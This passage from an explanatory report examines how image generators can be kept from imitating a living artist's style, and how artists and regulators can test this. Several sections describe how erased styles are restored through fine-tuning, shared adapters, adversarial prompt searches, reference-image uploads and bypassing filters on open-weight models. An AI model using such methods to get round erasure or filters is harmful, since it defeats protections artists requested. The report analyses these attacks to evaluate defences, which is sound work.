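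For CeFlune, the rate was 99% before the training, 6.5% halfway through and 0% at the end. ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune all ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. AdvUnlearn fell only from 92% to 72.5%. Some of the weaker methods started from lower rates; UCE had suppressed the style in only about 44% of pictures before the training. The test also counted the style as present if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top ten guesses, which is a low threshold for reporting a return.

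CeFlune collapsed under new training even though it resisted searches for other inputs better than any other method in the same study. The two kinds of resistance are evidently different, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

AdvUnlearn probably did better because it edits the text encoder, while the new adapters changed only the image network. The image network kept receiving the encoder's altered version of "Van Gogh", which made it harder to reconnect the name with the style. This explanation fits Xiang and colleagues' results, in which altered prompts failed against AdvUnlearn but methods that avoided the encoder's normal output often worked. The image network could apparently still produce Van Gogh's style, so someone who also retrained the encoder might bring it back much faster than the 72.5% figure suggests.

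Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, retaught five painters' styles to models edited with ESD and UCE, either by reversing ESD's training objective or by training on example pictures. For ESD, reversing the objective raised the average match between the generated pictures and the style descriptions from 0.093 to 0.217, close to the original model's 0.219. In a timing test on an erased object, both methods took less than seven minutes.

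The results with example pictures are harder to believe. For Caravaggio, the match score rose from 0.099 to 0.971, more than four times the original model's score. A picture that fits its description well usually has a CLIP score of around 0.3, so the 0.971 was probably on a different scale. The styles may well have returned, but we can't conclude from these numbers that the retrained models imitated the painters better than the original did.

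Easy relearning can even be useful. Li and colleagues point out that the requirement to erase a concept may change. If Lind withdrew her opt-out, a developer could restore her style with an adapter instead of starting over from the old weights.

### What fast relearning can prove

Liu and Zhang conclude that the styles had been dormant in the edited models. They may be right, but a quick return doesn't prove it, because a model can also quickly learn a style it never had. Ren and colleagues trained a model almost entirely on photographs, and it then learned painters' styles from a few dozen examples each, while Li and colleagues used 2,000 examples.

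A proper test needs a comparison model that never saw the artist's work but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the edited model learns to imitate Lind after 20 rounds of training and the comparison model needs 200, the edited model must have kept something that helped. If both need 20, training on the new pictures is enough to explain the result. Neither relearning study included such a comparison. The photograph model wouldn't be ideal for this purpose because it had seen almost no paintings, so it might learn slowly only because it first had to learn what watercolor looks like.

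Liu and Zhang's reversed objective could in principle be better evidence, because it doesn't need new pictures. But in their formula, the training target contains the symbol for the original model. If the original model supplied that target, the edited copy was relearning the style from it, and the result again doesn't show what remained of the style in the copy after editing.

A style that returns by accident reveals more about what the model retained. Four photographs of a dog contain nothing of Van Gogh's style, so if it reappears after training on them, it must come from what the model already held. The modest rise from 2% to 10% for ESD is therefore better evidence of a surviving style than CeFlune's fall from 99% to 0%. Searches for other inputs provide evidence of intermediate strength. They leave the weights unchanged, but a search that uses example pictures can bring in some information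 from them.

If anyone can restore the style in minutes, whether it survived the edit makes little practical difference to Lind, but it matters more for her output opt-out. On the Munich court's view that a model can contain copies of the works it has memorized, an edited model that still holds one of her paintings could infringe, while a model that relearned her style from someone else's files would be that person's responsibility. The filled-in piece of *The Starry Night* shows that an edit can hide a particular painting without deleting it.

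### Reference pictures and shared adapters

Most users will never run a search or train a model, but if the model they use accepts reference pictures, they can upload one of Lind's paintings and ask for a harbor that looks like it. The request doesn't need her name, so breaking the link between her name and her style doesn't stop it.

One of the attacks Li and colleagues tested used pictures as input, altered to get around the erasure. Averaged over six concepts, it succeeded against UCE 91% of the time, ESD 86%, AdvUnlearn 62%, STEREO 50% and CeFlune 45%. An unaltered picture would probably be worse at recovering an erased object. But it may not need to recover a style, since it already shows the colors and brushwork to copy. StyleAligned, which Ren and colleagues used to copy style from a reference picture, worked well on a model trained on art and poorly on one trained without it. Its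 success therefore depends on the model's general ability to paint, which an edit aimed at one artist is meant to preserve.

A provider can check uploads against fingerprints of Lind's 300 pictures, which would catch uploads of those pictures but not a picture that someone else had made in her style. If the provider refused every upload that resembled her work, it would also turn away artists who wanted to develop their own watercolors.

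One person with some skill and a set of pictures can train an adapter that makes a model relearn a suppressed style, and everyone else can download it. Adapters often work on other models of the same design, so one trained for the original model may also work on an edited version. Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each edited model, so they didn't test how well a ready-made one would work.

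The rules of adapter-sharing sites therefore matter a lot. CivitAI, where Lykon posted the Rutkowski adapter, banned models of real people's likenesses in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. The ban covers models of Lind's face but not of her style. Lykon offered to remove the adapter as a courtesy, but another uploader could refuse to do so.

Copyright complaints give artists some leverage over these sites, because in the US and the EU a site that ignores a valid complaint about infringing material risks becoming liable for it. Lind would have a good case if the uploader had posted her paintings next to the adapter as samples, or if the sample images copied one of her scenes. She would have a weaker case against the adapter file itself, because she would need to show that it could reproduce particular works and not just her style.

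A site could do more than the law requires and let verified artists block adapters that use their names, much as CivitAI now blocks likenesses. Uploaders could rename the file "lantern watercolor", but then fewer people looking for Lind's style would find it. Like the name filters on hosted models, such a rule would stop casual imitation but do little to stop determined imitators, who could share files privately.

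### Hosted and open-weight models

Users of a hosted model can't retrain the weights unless the provider lets them. They also can't run most searches for a suppressed style, since five of the six recovery methods that Li and colleagues compare need access to the model's internals. The exception, Ring-A-Bell, succeeded 23% of the time against UCE and 19% against ESD, but less than 3% of the time against STEREO and AdvUnlearn. People may still find a prompt on an open-weight model and try it on a hosted one. They also don't need special access to describe a style's features, such as violet shadows, or to upload a painting.

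The provider's own updates are a less obvious risk. If the provider erases Lind's style in January and fine-tunes the model in March to draw better hands, some of her style may return unintentionally. The provider can test for this after each update and repeat the erasure if necessary. If it lets customers load adapters or train on their own pictures, it loses much of the advantage of hosting.

The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that users have already downloaded. *Unstable Unlearning* raises the question of who is responsible when a user fine-tunes a supposedly safe model and unknowingly brings back what the developer had removed. It seems reasonable to expect the developer to test common kinds of fine-tuning before release, since an ordinary user who fine-tunes a model on pictures of a dog has no reason to check whether it can imitate Nora Lind's style again. Someone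 who trains an adapter on her paintings, however, is mainly responsible for the result.

Erasure still makes an open-weight model less likely to imitate Lind when a user types her name, and many users won't try anything further. But earlier, unedited versions often remain available, so people who want the style may not need to restore it. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that no existing method of this kind, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately trains on the erased concept. A developer who releases the weights can promise Lind that it has suppressed her style in the published version, but can't promise that the style will stay suppressed.

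## What artists can test from the outside

Lind may want to know whether a model still imitates her and whether its developer trained it on her pictures. These need separate tests, because she can check for imitation with ordinary access to the model, but finding out about training takes much more.

### Choosing test prompts

Lind could generate the same scene twice from the same starting noise, once with "in the style of Nora Lind" in the prompt and once without. Any difference then comes from those words. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) made comparisons like this with the names of 110 artists and found that a name changes the picture less when the prompt is long. Guessing whether a prompt had named an artist would be right 50% of the time. A detector built on the style similarity score CSD was right 92.5% of the time for short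 prompts, but only 70.2% for long ones written by real users.

Short prompts are therefore the best place to start, but an artist who tests only her name could miss a lot. When Su and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, artists' names often had little or no effect, though they thought the models might still produce a style if the prompt described it. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, 74.5% named no artist.

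Lind should also try prompts that describe violet shadows and white-edged lanterns. Those results are harder to interpret, because any good model will draw white edges if the prompt asks for them. She would have to look for features of her style that the prompt didn't mention.

### How the style score works

CSD comes from a network that turns a picture into 768 numbers. Somepalli and colleagues started with CLIP and trained it further on 511,921 pictures with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. Training made the numbers more similar for pictures that shared a tag and less similar for pictures that shared none. They also trained the network to produce similar numbers for flipped, rotated and resized versions of a picture. They left out blurred and recolored versions, which are common in this kind of training, because blurring and recoloring change a picture's style.

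To compare two pictures, a program treats their lists of numbers, a and b, as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Lind could score a generated picture against each of her own works and average the scores.

CSD is fairly good at recognizing who made a painting. In a test with 1,119 artists, the picture it ranked closest to a given painting was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 0.09% for guessing. It was also more accurate than 30 untrained people at choosing which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth.

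There is less evidence that CSD agrees with people about whether two pictures look alike. *World Editing* (2026) compared its scores with the majority view of nine people on whether 40 textures matched a video game's art style. The AUC, the chance that CSD scores a random match above a random mismatch, was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Game textures are very different from watercolors, so CSD may do better on Lind's work. But *StyleJudge* (2026) found similar problems with other automatic measures. One common measure agreed weakly with human ratings of style transfer, another showed no clear relation to them, and a third tended to give better scores to results that people rated worse.

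CSD may also share some of the generators' biases. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) warns that many image generators rely on CLIP, so CLIP may recognize the requested style in their output because of a shared bias rather than a faithful imitation. CSD was built from CLIP, so its scores could have the same problem.

### Artists the score confuses

A high score is evidence of Lind's style only if her own works resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) tested this condition on 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. For 20 of the artists, the median similarity among their own works was lower than the median similarity between their works and those of at least one other artist.

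One of them was the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan. His works had a higher median similarity to those of Ivan Shishkin, who painted similar forests, than to one another (0.319 versus 0.289).

The same problem appeared in images from four current generators, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2. CSD ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 images imitating four artists who met the condition, but for only 1 of 92 imitating four who didn't. It ranked Shishkin first for most of the images meant to imitate Levitan. Even real works by the four artists who didn't meet the condition usually failed the test, so a low rank doesn't show that a generator failed to imitate them.

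A high rank can mislead too. All the Goya works in the collection were etchings. When Frochte left Goya's name out of the prompts and asked only for an etching of a given subject, CSD still ranked Goya first for all 18 images. Lind should therefore compare her work with that of several other watercolorists. Otherwise, a high score may reflect little more than the use of watercolor.

Levitan's real paintings score only about 0.29 against one another, which is another reason not to treat a score below 0.5 as a sign that a style is absent. Lind should first score her own works against each other and use the result as her baseline.

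None of these tests covers an artist as little known as Lind. Su and colleagues found that CSD performed relatively well on artists whom the other methods hadn't been trained on, but even those artists came from a list of the names most often used in prompts. Her 300 pictures do give her an advantage. In one large collection, the share of artists who failed Frochte's condition fell from 27.5% when ten works by each artist were used to 11.9% when all their works were used.

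She can also judge a whole set of generated pictures together. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Basu and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on works by 372 artists with at least 100 pictures each. It matched 72.8% of pictures held out of training to the right artist. For 89.3% of the artists, it correctly matched at least half of their held-out pictures. The classifier takes minutes to train, so Lind could add her portfolio to the training data and see whether it assigns most of a model's "Nora Lind" pictures to her.

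Moayeri and colleagues also built a version that lists the features behind a match, such as medium, colors and shapes. It is less accurate, at 61.6%, but a judge could check the features it lists. Because every automatic score has such gaps, Lind would still want people to compare the pictures with her real work without knowing which prompts used her name.

### What 300 clean pictures show

Suppose Lind draws 300 prompts at random from a large list of requests for her style, generates one picture for each, and finds no imitation. If the true rate of imitation is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with what she saw:

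(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If an artist generates 300 pictures and none of them imitates her work, she can be 95% confident that the rate of imitation is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pictures with no imitations. If users made 10,000 similar requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 imitations a day.

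This limit holds only if she recognizes every imitation. If she catches only half, it doubles to about 2%. Ten pictures from each of 30 prompts would also be weaker evidence than one picture from each of 300, because pictures from the same prompt tend to give the same result.

The limit applies only to prompts like those on her list. If all 300 named her, it doesn't cover prompts that describe her style instead. Someone who searches for a way around the control may still find one, as researchers did with several edited models. The result also applies only to the version she tested, so she would need to repeat the test after an update.

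A clean result doesn't reveal why the style is missing, either, as the conflicting reports about Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion showed.

### Why imitation doesn't prove training

Even if the model imitates Lind, she can't conclude that its developer used her pictures. Someone else may have taught it her style after the developer trained it. Ren and colleagues showed that this can work even on a model trained on almost no art.

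It is stronger evidence if an unmodified model imitates her style when prompted with her name. The model must have learned to connect "Nora Lind" with lanterns and violet shadows from its training data. But that data could have been imitations labeled with her name, which her training opt-out doesn't necessarily cover.

A near-copy of a particular painting is much better evidence that a model was trained on an artist's work than a similar style is. But models rarely produce near-copies, even of famous works. Moayeri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 Van Gogh works by title, and the vast majority of the results were far from duplicates, though they often had his style. So if Lind finds no copies of her paintings, that is little evidence that the developer left them out of the training data.

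### Testing a single picture

Membership inference tries to detect whether a work was used for training, without needing to find a copy of it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the task as using access to a model to determine whether a given record was in its training data. This can work because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on.

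To test whether a diffusion model was trained on one of Lind's paintings, a program adds a known amount of noise to the painting and has the model predict that noise. If the error is below a chosen threshold, the program reports that the model was probably trained on the painting. The amount of noise has to be moderate, because the prediction is easy for any picture when there is too little noise and hard for every picture when there is too much.

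The test is weak on large models. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) tried four versions of it on eight diffusion models, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of pictures the models had not trained on. The best version correctly flagged an average of 2.18% of the pictures they had trained on, and 5.57% on the model where it worked best. A flag on one painting is therefore very weak evidence that a model trained on it.

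Many weak results can add up, though. Suppose Lind tests 100 works at a false-alarm rate of 1% and gets 6 hits. If the model had trained on none of them, she would expect about one. The chance of 6 or more is

1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), for k = 0 to 5

which is about 0.0005. (A common approximation gives 0.0006.) This looks like overwhelming evidence, but it depends on two assumptions.

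The tests have to be independent. Suppose the 100 works are ten series of ten nearly identical pictures of night markets, and every picture in a series gets the same result. A single false alarm then produces ten hits, and the chance of at least 6 hits rises to almost 10%.

The 1% false-hit rate also has to hold for pictures like hers. If she set it using varied photographs, but the model predicts simple watercolors more accurately, the true rate for her work might be 4%. The chance of 6 or more false hits would then be about 21%. She needs to set the rate using comparable works that she knows were not in the training data.

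Fewer than 6 hits would not show that the developer left the works out of training. If the model had trained on all 100 works and the test detected an average of 2.18% of them, the test would reach 6 hits only about 2% of the time. At the best detection rate, 5.57%, it would reach 6 hits about half the time.

### Testing a whole portfolio

Dataset inference tests whether a developer used a collection, and it combines the strength of each result instead of counting hits. To use CDI, a method by Dubiński and colleagues, Lind would supply published works and comparable unpublished ones. The program runs several membership tests on every picture, then uses part of each group to learn which combination of results best separates published works from unpublished ones. It applies that combination to the remaining pictures and checks whether the published ones score significantly higher.

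In their experiments, as few as 70 works were enough to identify use with more than 99% confidence, and the method still worked when the model had trained on only some of the works. They report no false positives. But the models' training and test pictures came from the same public datasets, so the two groups were comparable. Lind's unpublished works might not be comparable to the published ones, because they might be sketches and rejects.

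CDI also needs more access than a hosted service normally gives. The tester has to feed the model chosen noisy pictures and read its noise predictions, and some of the tests require access to the weights. Dubiński and colleagues envisage a trusted arbitrator running the tests in a legal dispute.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that tries to estimate, without relying on unpublished works, how much of a collection the developer used. The method uses another kind of generator to redraw each picture and treats the new versions as unused. It also passes the originals through that generator's compression so that both groups have the same digital traces. It then runs membership tests on both groups and estimates what mixture of used and unused pictures would explain the originals' scores.

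The table shows the average error in the estimated share, in percentage points, on five large image models. The ranges cover four ways of calculating the estimate.

| Model | 1,000 works, real unused works for comparison | 1,000 works, redrawn versions | 100 works, redrawn versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-XL | 4.5–11.0 | 8.1–10.8 | 13.3–22.4 |
| RAR-XXL | 4.1–8.6 | 5.8–8.3 | 9.7–20.3 |
| VAR-24 | 8.0–17.4 | 11.2–12.6 | 16.7–22.6 |
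| VAR-30 | 3.6–9.7 | 9.7–10.1 | 13.5–21.4 |
| DiT-RF-XL (diffusion) | 6.5–9.5 | 21.9–27.9 | 21.7–47.5 |

The method works fairly well on the first four models, which build a picture piece by piece, but much worse on the diffusion model. If that model had trained on half of a 1,000-picture collection, an estimate that was off by the average error of 22 points would be 28% or 72%. Real works that the model hadn't trained on would help a lot, but Lind would need to have some.

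The method also can't establish whether a developer used any of her pictures. Łapacz and colleagues left out the case where the true share is zero, because they consider it a problem for dataset inference. An estimate of 20% would therefore be weak evidence against a developer who denied using any. The researchers tested models that generate images of ImageNet categories, such as dog breeds, so the results may not carry over to generators that follow written prompts.

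*Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) reports an average AUC above 80% on four models. Its examples of pictures not used in training came from recent uploads, so the method may have partly detected differences between old and new pictures.

### Whether such tests can prove use

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these methods can't provide convincing proof because nobody can establish their false-alarm rate. To measure that rate, Lind would need to know how the same model would have behaved if the developer had trained it without her pictures. She doesn't know what else was in the training data, and she can't afford to train another large model.

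The usual substitutes have problems. Lind could compare her old works with paintings she made after the model's training ended. But if her style or subjects have changed, the model might do better on the old ones for that reason alone. Works from just before and just after the cutoff would be more alike, but she may have only a few, and the developer may have last visited her site too early to collect the ones from just before the cutoff.

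Comparing against unpublished works from the same period avoids the problem of time, but publication itself can still affect the result. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. The published version would still be more familiar to a model that had never trained on the books, because articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter are common on the web. Similarly, fans' drawings based on Lind's published night-market paintings could make those paintings more familiar to a model than the unpublished ones in her drawer.

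*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often wrongly flag unused examples that resemble the training data. In the paper's courtroom scenario, the accused developer runs the auditor's test on such examples and shows the judge how often the test is wrong. A developer could challenge Lind's evidence in the same way, using unused pictures by other lantern painters.

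CISPA, the German research center where some of CDI's developers work, is more confident. On its website, Koltermann (2025) writes in *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used* that the technique "can prove" whether a developer trained on specific images. That claim is too strong for a real dispute, where nobody can check that the two groups of pictures are comparable. *idSCD* (2026), which introduces a related test for text models, calls its results "statistical evidence rather than definitive proof", especially in legal settings. A strong CDI result could still help Lind persuade a court to look further.

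### Random choices and planted marks

Artists can make the evidence much stronger if they prepare before a developer collects their work. Lind could finish 200 paintings, choose 100 at random to publish, and keep the rest private. The two groups would then differ only by chance, which removes the objection about sketches and rejects. Fans could still draw pictures based on the published half, however, and holding back 100 paintings would cost Lind income because she makes her living by showing her work.

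A planted mark avoids both problems. Lind could make a list of 1,000 meaningless codes, choose one at random, and hide it in the text of her website. Someone with access to the model would then measure how well it predicts each code and rank all 1,000. If the model never trained on the chosen code, that code's rank is random, so the chance that it lands in the top 10 is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule that the false-alarm rate is at most the number of top ranks that count as a detection divided by the number of codes. The test doesn't require retraining the model or guessing what else it trained on.

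Other researchers have called such marks "copyright traps". For the calculation to hold, Lind has to choose the code at random and record the full list beforehand, or a developer could say she picked a high-ranking code afterwards. The code also has to be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to repeat it elsewhere. If she planted separate codes on two pages and both ranked in the top 1%, the chance of a coincidence would fall to 1 in 10,000.

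The method suits text better than pictures. An image model would be trained on the code only if it were in a picture's caption, and some developers replace captions with ones generated by another model, as in the photograph dataset that Ren and colleagues used. A single code might also leave too faint a trace to detect, so a failed test would prove nothing. The test would also miss the 40 copies on other people's sites, which wouldn't carry her code.

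A watermark spreads the random mark through the work. Zhang and colleagues describe text whose author secretly favors certain words. A model trained on the text can pick up that preference, and researchers have detected it when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. Lind would need an equivalent watermark for pictures that survives resizing and training, and she can't add it to copies that people have already saved.

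Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction, in which the model reproduces a substantial part of a work, as evidence of training. If a short prompt returned one of Lind's paintings with the same stalls, figures and arrangement of lanterns, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. The copy might have come from the poster shop rather than her own site, but the developer would still have trained on her work.

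### What a filter hides

Extraction is also the evidence an output filter is most likely to hide, because it withholds the near-copies that would support Lind's claim. Blocking her name or rewriting her prompts has a similar effect, since the model never receives the request she meant to test.

Lind should therefore count refusals separately. Suppose the service refuses 120 of her 300 requests and the other 180 produce pictures that show no imitation. The 1% limit still holds for what users of the service would get, because none of the 300 requests produced an imitation. But she has seen the model answer only 180 requests, so the limit for the model itself rises to about 1.7% and applies only to the kinds of prompt that got through. If the filter refuses every prompt that names her, she has learned nothing about how the model would respond to her name.

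A refusal isn't evidence that the model was trained on an artist's work either. The provider may have blocked her name because she asked it to, or because it blocks the names of all living artists.

Lind or a technically skilled friend could bypass the filter on an open-weight model and read the noise predictions that CDI needs. She would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to run the same tests on a hosted model.

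## What regulators can check with records and access

Unlike Lind, a regulator can get a developer's internal records and direct access to a hosted model. How useful each is depends on which control the developer claims to have used.

### Evidence for each control

To check training-data exclusion, an inspector mainly needs records. Crawl logs show which pages a crawler visited and when, and what each site's robots.txt file contained at the time. A list of the files in the final dataset shows what remained after filtering. The inspector can then compute fingerprints of Lind's 300 pictures and search the stored dataset for matches. That search could find the 40 copies on other people's sites, which the crawl logs wouldn't connect to her.

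To check erasure, the inspector runs the same prompts from the same starting noise through the original and the edited weights, then tries the searches and fine-tuning that have restored erased styles in experiments. Without the original weights, the inspector couldn't tell whether the edit had removed Lind's style or the model had never learned it.

Steering and filters don't change the model's weights, so the main record of them is the configuration history. It should show when Lind's name went on the list, what threshold the provider set and which model versions the control covered. The inspector also has to test the live service, because a filter can be on and still miss most imitations. A provider might filter requests in its own app but not those from other companies' software, so the tests should cover every route to the model.

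### The EU's public summary of training data

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. This duty began on August 2, 2025, for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the summary, which covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not material that a model retrieves while answering a question.

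For images, the developer ticks one of three sizes: under a million, a million to a billion, or over a billion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes these broad ranges, having proposed precise figures. The other answers depend on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the developer names and links to the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of its public data of that type.
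- For licensed data, it only has to say that it has licenses and for which types of content.
- For other private datasets, a general description is enough unless the dataset is publicly known.
- For scraped data, it names its crawlers, describes how they behave and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. A small company can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The developer also describes how it respected opt-outs. It doesn't have to list individual works, because the Commission decided that such a list would go beyond the "summary" the law requires.

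If a developer scraped a billion pictures from 10 million domains, it would have to list a million of those domains. The average domain supplied 100 pictures, and most probably supplied fewer, since a few huge sites raise the average. Lind's site, with 300, might make the list. If it did, she would know that the developer had used something from her site, but not which pictures. The pinboard site would almost certainly be listed too, but that wouldn't tell her whether the developer had taken the copies of her work there.

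If Lind's site isn't on the list, it could still be one of the other nine million sites the developer scraped. The Commission recommends that developers answer when rights holders ask whether a particular domain was scraped, but answering is voluntary. The list also leaves out pictures the developer got from a public dataset. Lind would have to search that dataset herself, if it is still online.

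### The summaries companies have published

Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

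The prospect of fines seems to have led to more summaries being published. In August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The lab thought 46 other models still needed one, including the video generators Sora 2, from OpenAI, and Veo 3.1, from Google.

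The lab grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). These are its grades for some image generators.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO (Bria AI) | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly (Adobe) | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 (Black Forest Labs) | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 (Microsoft) | C+ | C |
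| GPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image (Meta) | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | C | D |
| Midjourney image and video models | D | D+ |

A high grade means the company filled in the template well, but an artist may still be unable to find her work in it. An earlier Bria model also scored well, but Bria said it had trained the model only on licensed data, and the template asks for little detail about such data.

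Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the company used more than a billion images. The company answers the template's question about the most relevant domains with ".com, .org, and .net" and "other global sites". It withholds the names of its crawlers as confidential, so Lind can't name them in her robots.txt file. It says it honored robots.txt "where appropriate" but doesn't explain when that was.

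Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) names a crawler, Bingbot. But Bingbot also collects pages for Microsoft's search engine, so Lind could lose visitors by blocking it. Microsoft describes the top 10% of domains by type, such as image hosts and social platforms, without naming any. The template calls for a list of these domains, so this answer looks inadequate.

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for Firefly Image Model 5, is more specific, naming Flickr.com and the public dataset OpenImages v7. Adobe says it searched selected sites for public-domain pictures and didn't crawl the web or rely on the text-and-data-mining exception. But if someone had uploaded Lind's painting to Flickr and wrongly marked it as public domain, she couldn't discover this from the summary.

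*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Artists would benefit most from being able to look up a picture in the dataset, and much less from a longer description of the dataset.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

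The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the detailed rules for these inspections. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and may inspect and change the system's state as it runs. With that access, an inspector could run all the tests for erasure, steering and filters described above. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would track the inspection, which makes it harder for the provider to treat the inspectors' requests differently from everyone else's. It can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

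These powers are less useful for enforcing a training opt-out. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in its summary correctly, but the Commission has said that it won't check work by work what a model was trained on. It can still act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The AI Office could therefore fine a developer for having no adequate policy for respecting robots.txt without establishing whether Lind's pictures were in the dataset. Lind would have to prove in court that they were.

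Draft EU rules of October 12, 2026, cover AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. They apply to systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to AI inside very large online platforms (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies under investigation would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The European Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a ten-year limit. The consultation closed on November 9, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

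This matters for filters because they are usually part of the system, not the model. But the AI Act's copyright duties fall on model providers. Closer supervision of a finished product doesn't by itself require anyone to block Lind's style.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported that the requests went to more than 30 unnamed providers and that some concerned copyright and transparency (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). This is fairly weak evidence, because the site cites law firms and not the letters. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied with the summary rule.

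Most public attention has gone to safety. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats incidents at AI companies, not copyright, as the first test of the rules, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) leads with safety questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither mentions a fine or formal proceedings over copyright.

### California's disclosure law and court discovery

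California's AB 2013 has required public summaries of training data since January 1, 2026. It currently reaches further back than the EU rule because it covers systems released since January 1, 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates and whether the data contains protected material. Developers don't have to list individual works or the main domains they scraped, though the EU requires the domains. Lind might learn that a developer's data included copyrighted pictures, but this would add little to what she could already guess.

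OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures under California's law described their training data in general terms, without detailing particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair-competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging even this level of disclosure. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and that complying could reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28.

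Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they used. On Techdirt, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls this practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works to check against. This is a strong objection to making developers work out who owns each picture, but a weaker one to making them keep a searchable record of their files, where owners could look for their own work.

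Court discovery, in which each side of an American lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence, can produce far more detail. Discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books, and the settlement included a searchable list of about 480,000 titles. An author could look up a single book there, which no public training summary allows. But the list showed only that Anthropic had downloaded a book, not that it had trained a particular model on it.

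Getting such evidence takes time and money. Lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI had to search the training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. They told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours on the search that month, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their results. Judges often keep discovery material confidential, so evidence from one artist's case may not help another artist.

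A claimant also needs some evidence to get that far, and Szpunar noted that Like Company had none about training. A European artist with only a suspicion could face the same difficulty, which the AI Act's summary was supposed to ease.

### Committing to a dataset

A developer could show an inspector from the AI Office or a court a cleaned-up dataset and claim that it was the one used for training. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, makes this harder. Changing even one pixel of an image produces a completely different code, and two different files are so unlikely to share a code that a match in practice proves they are identical.

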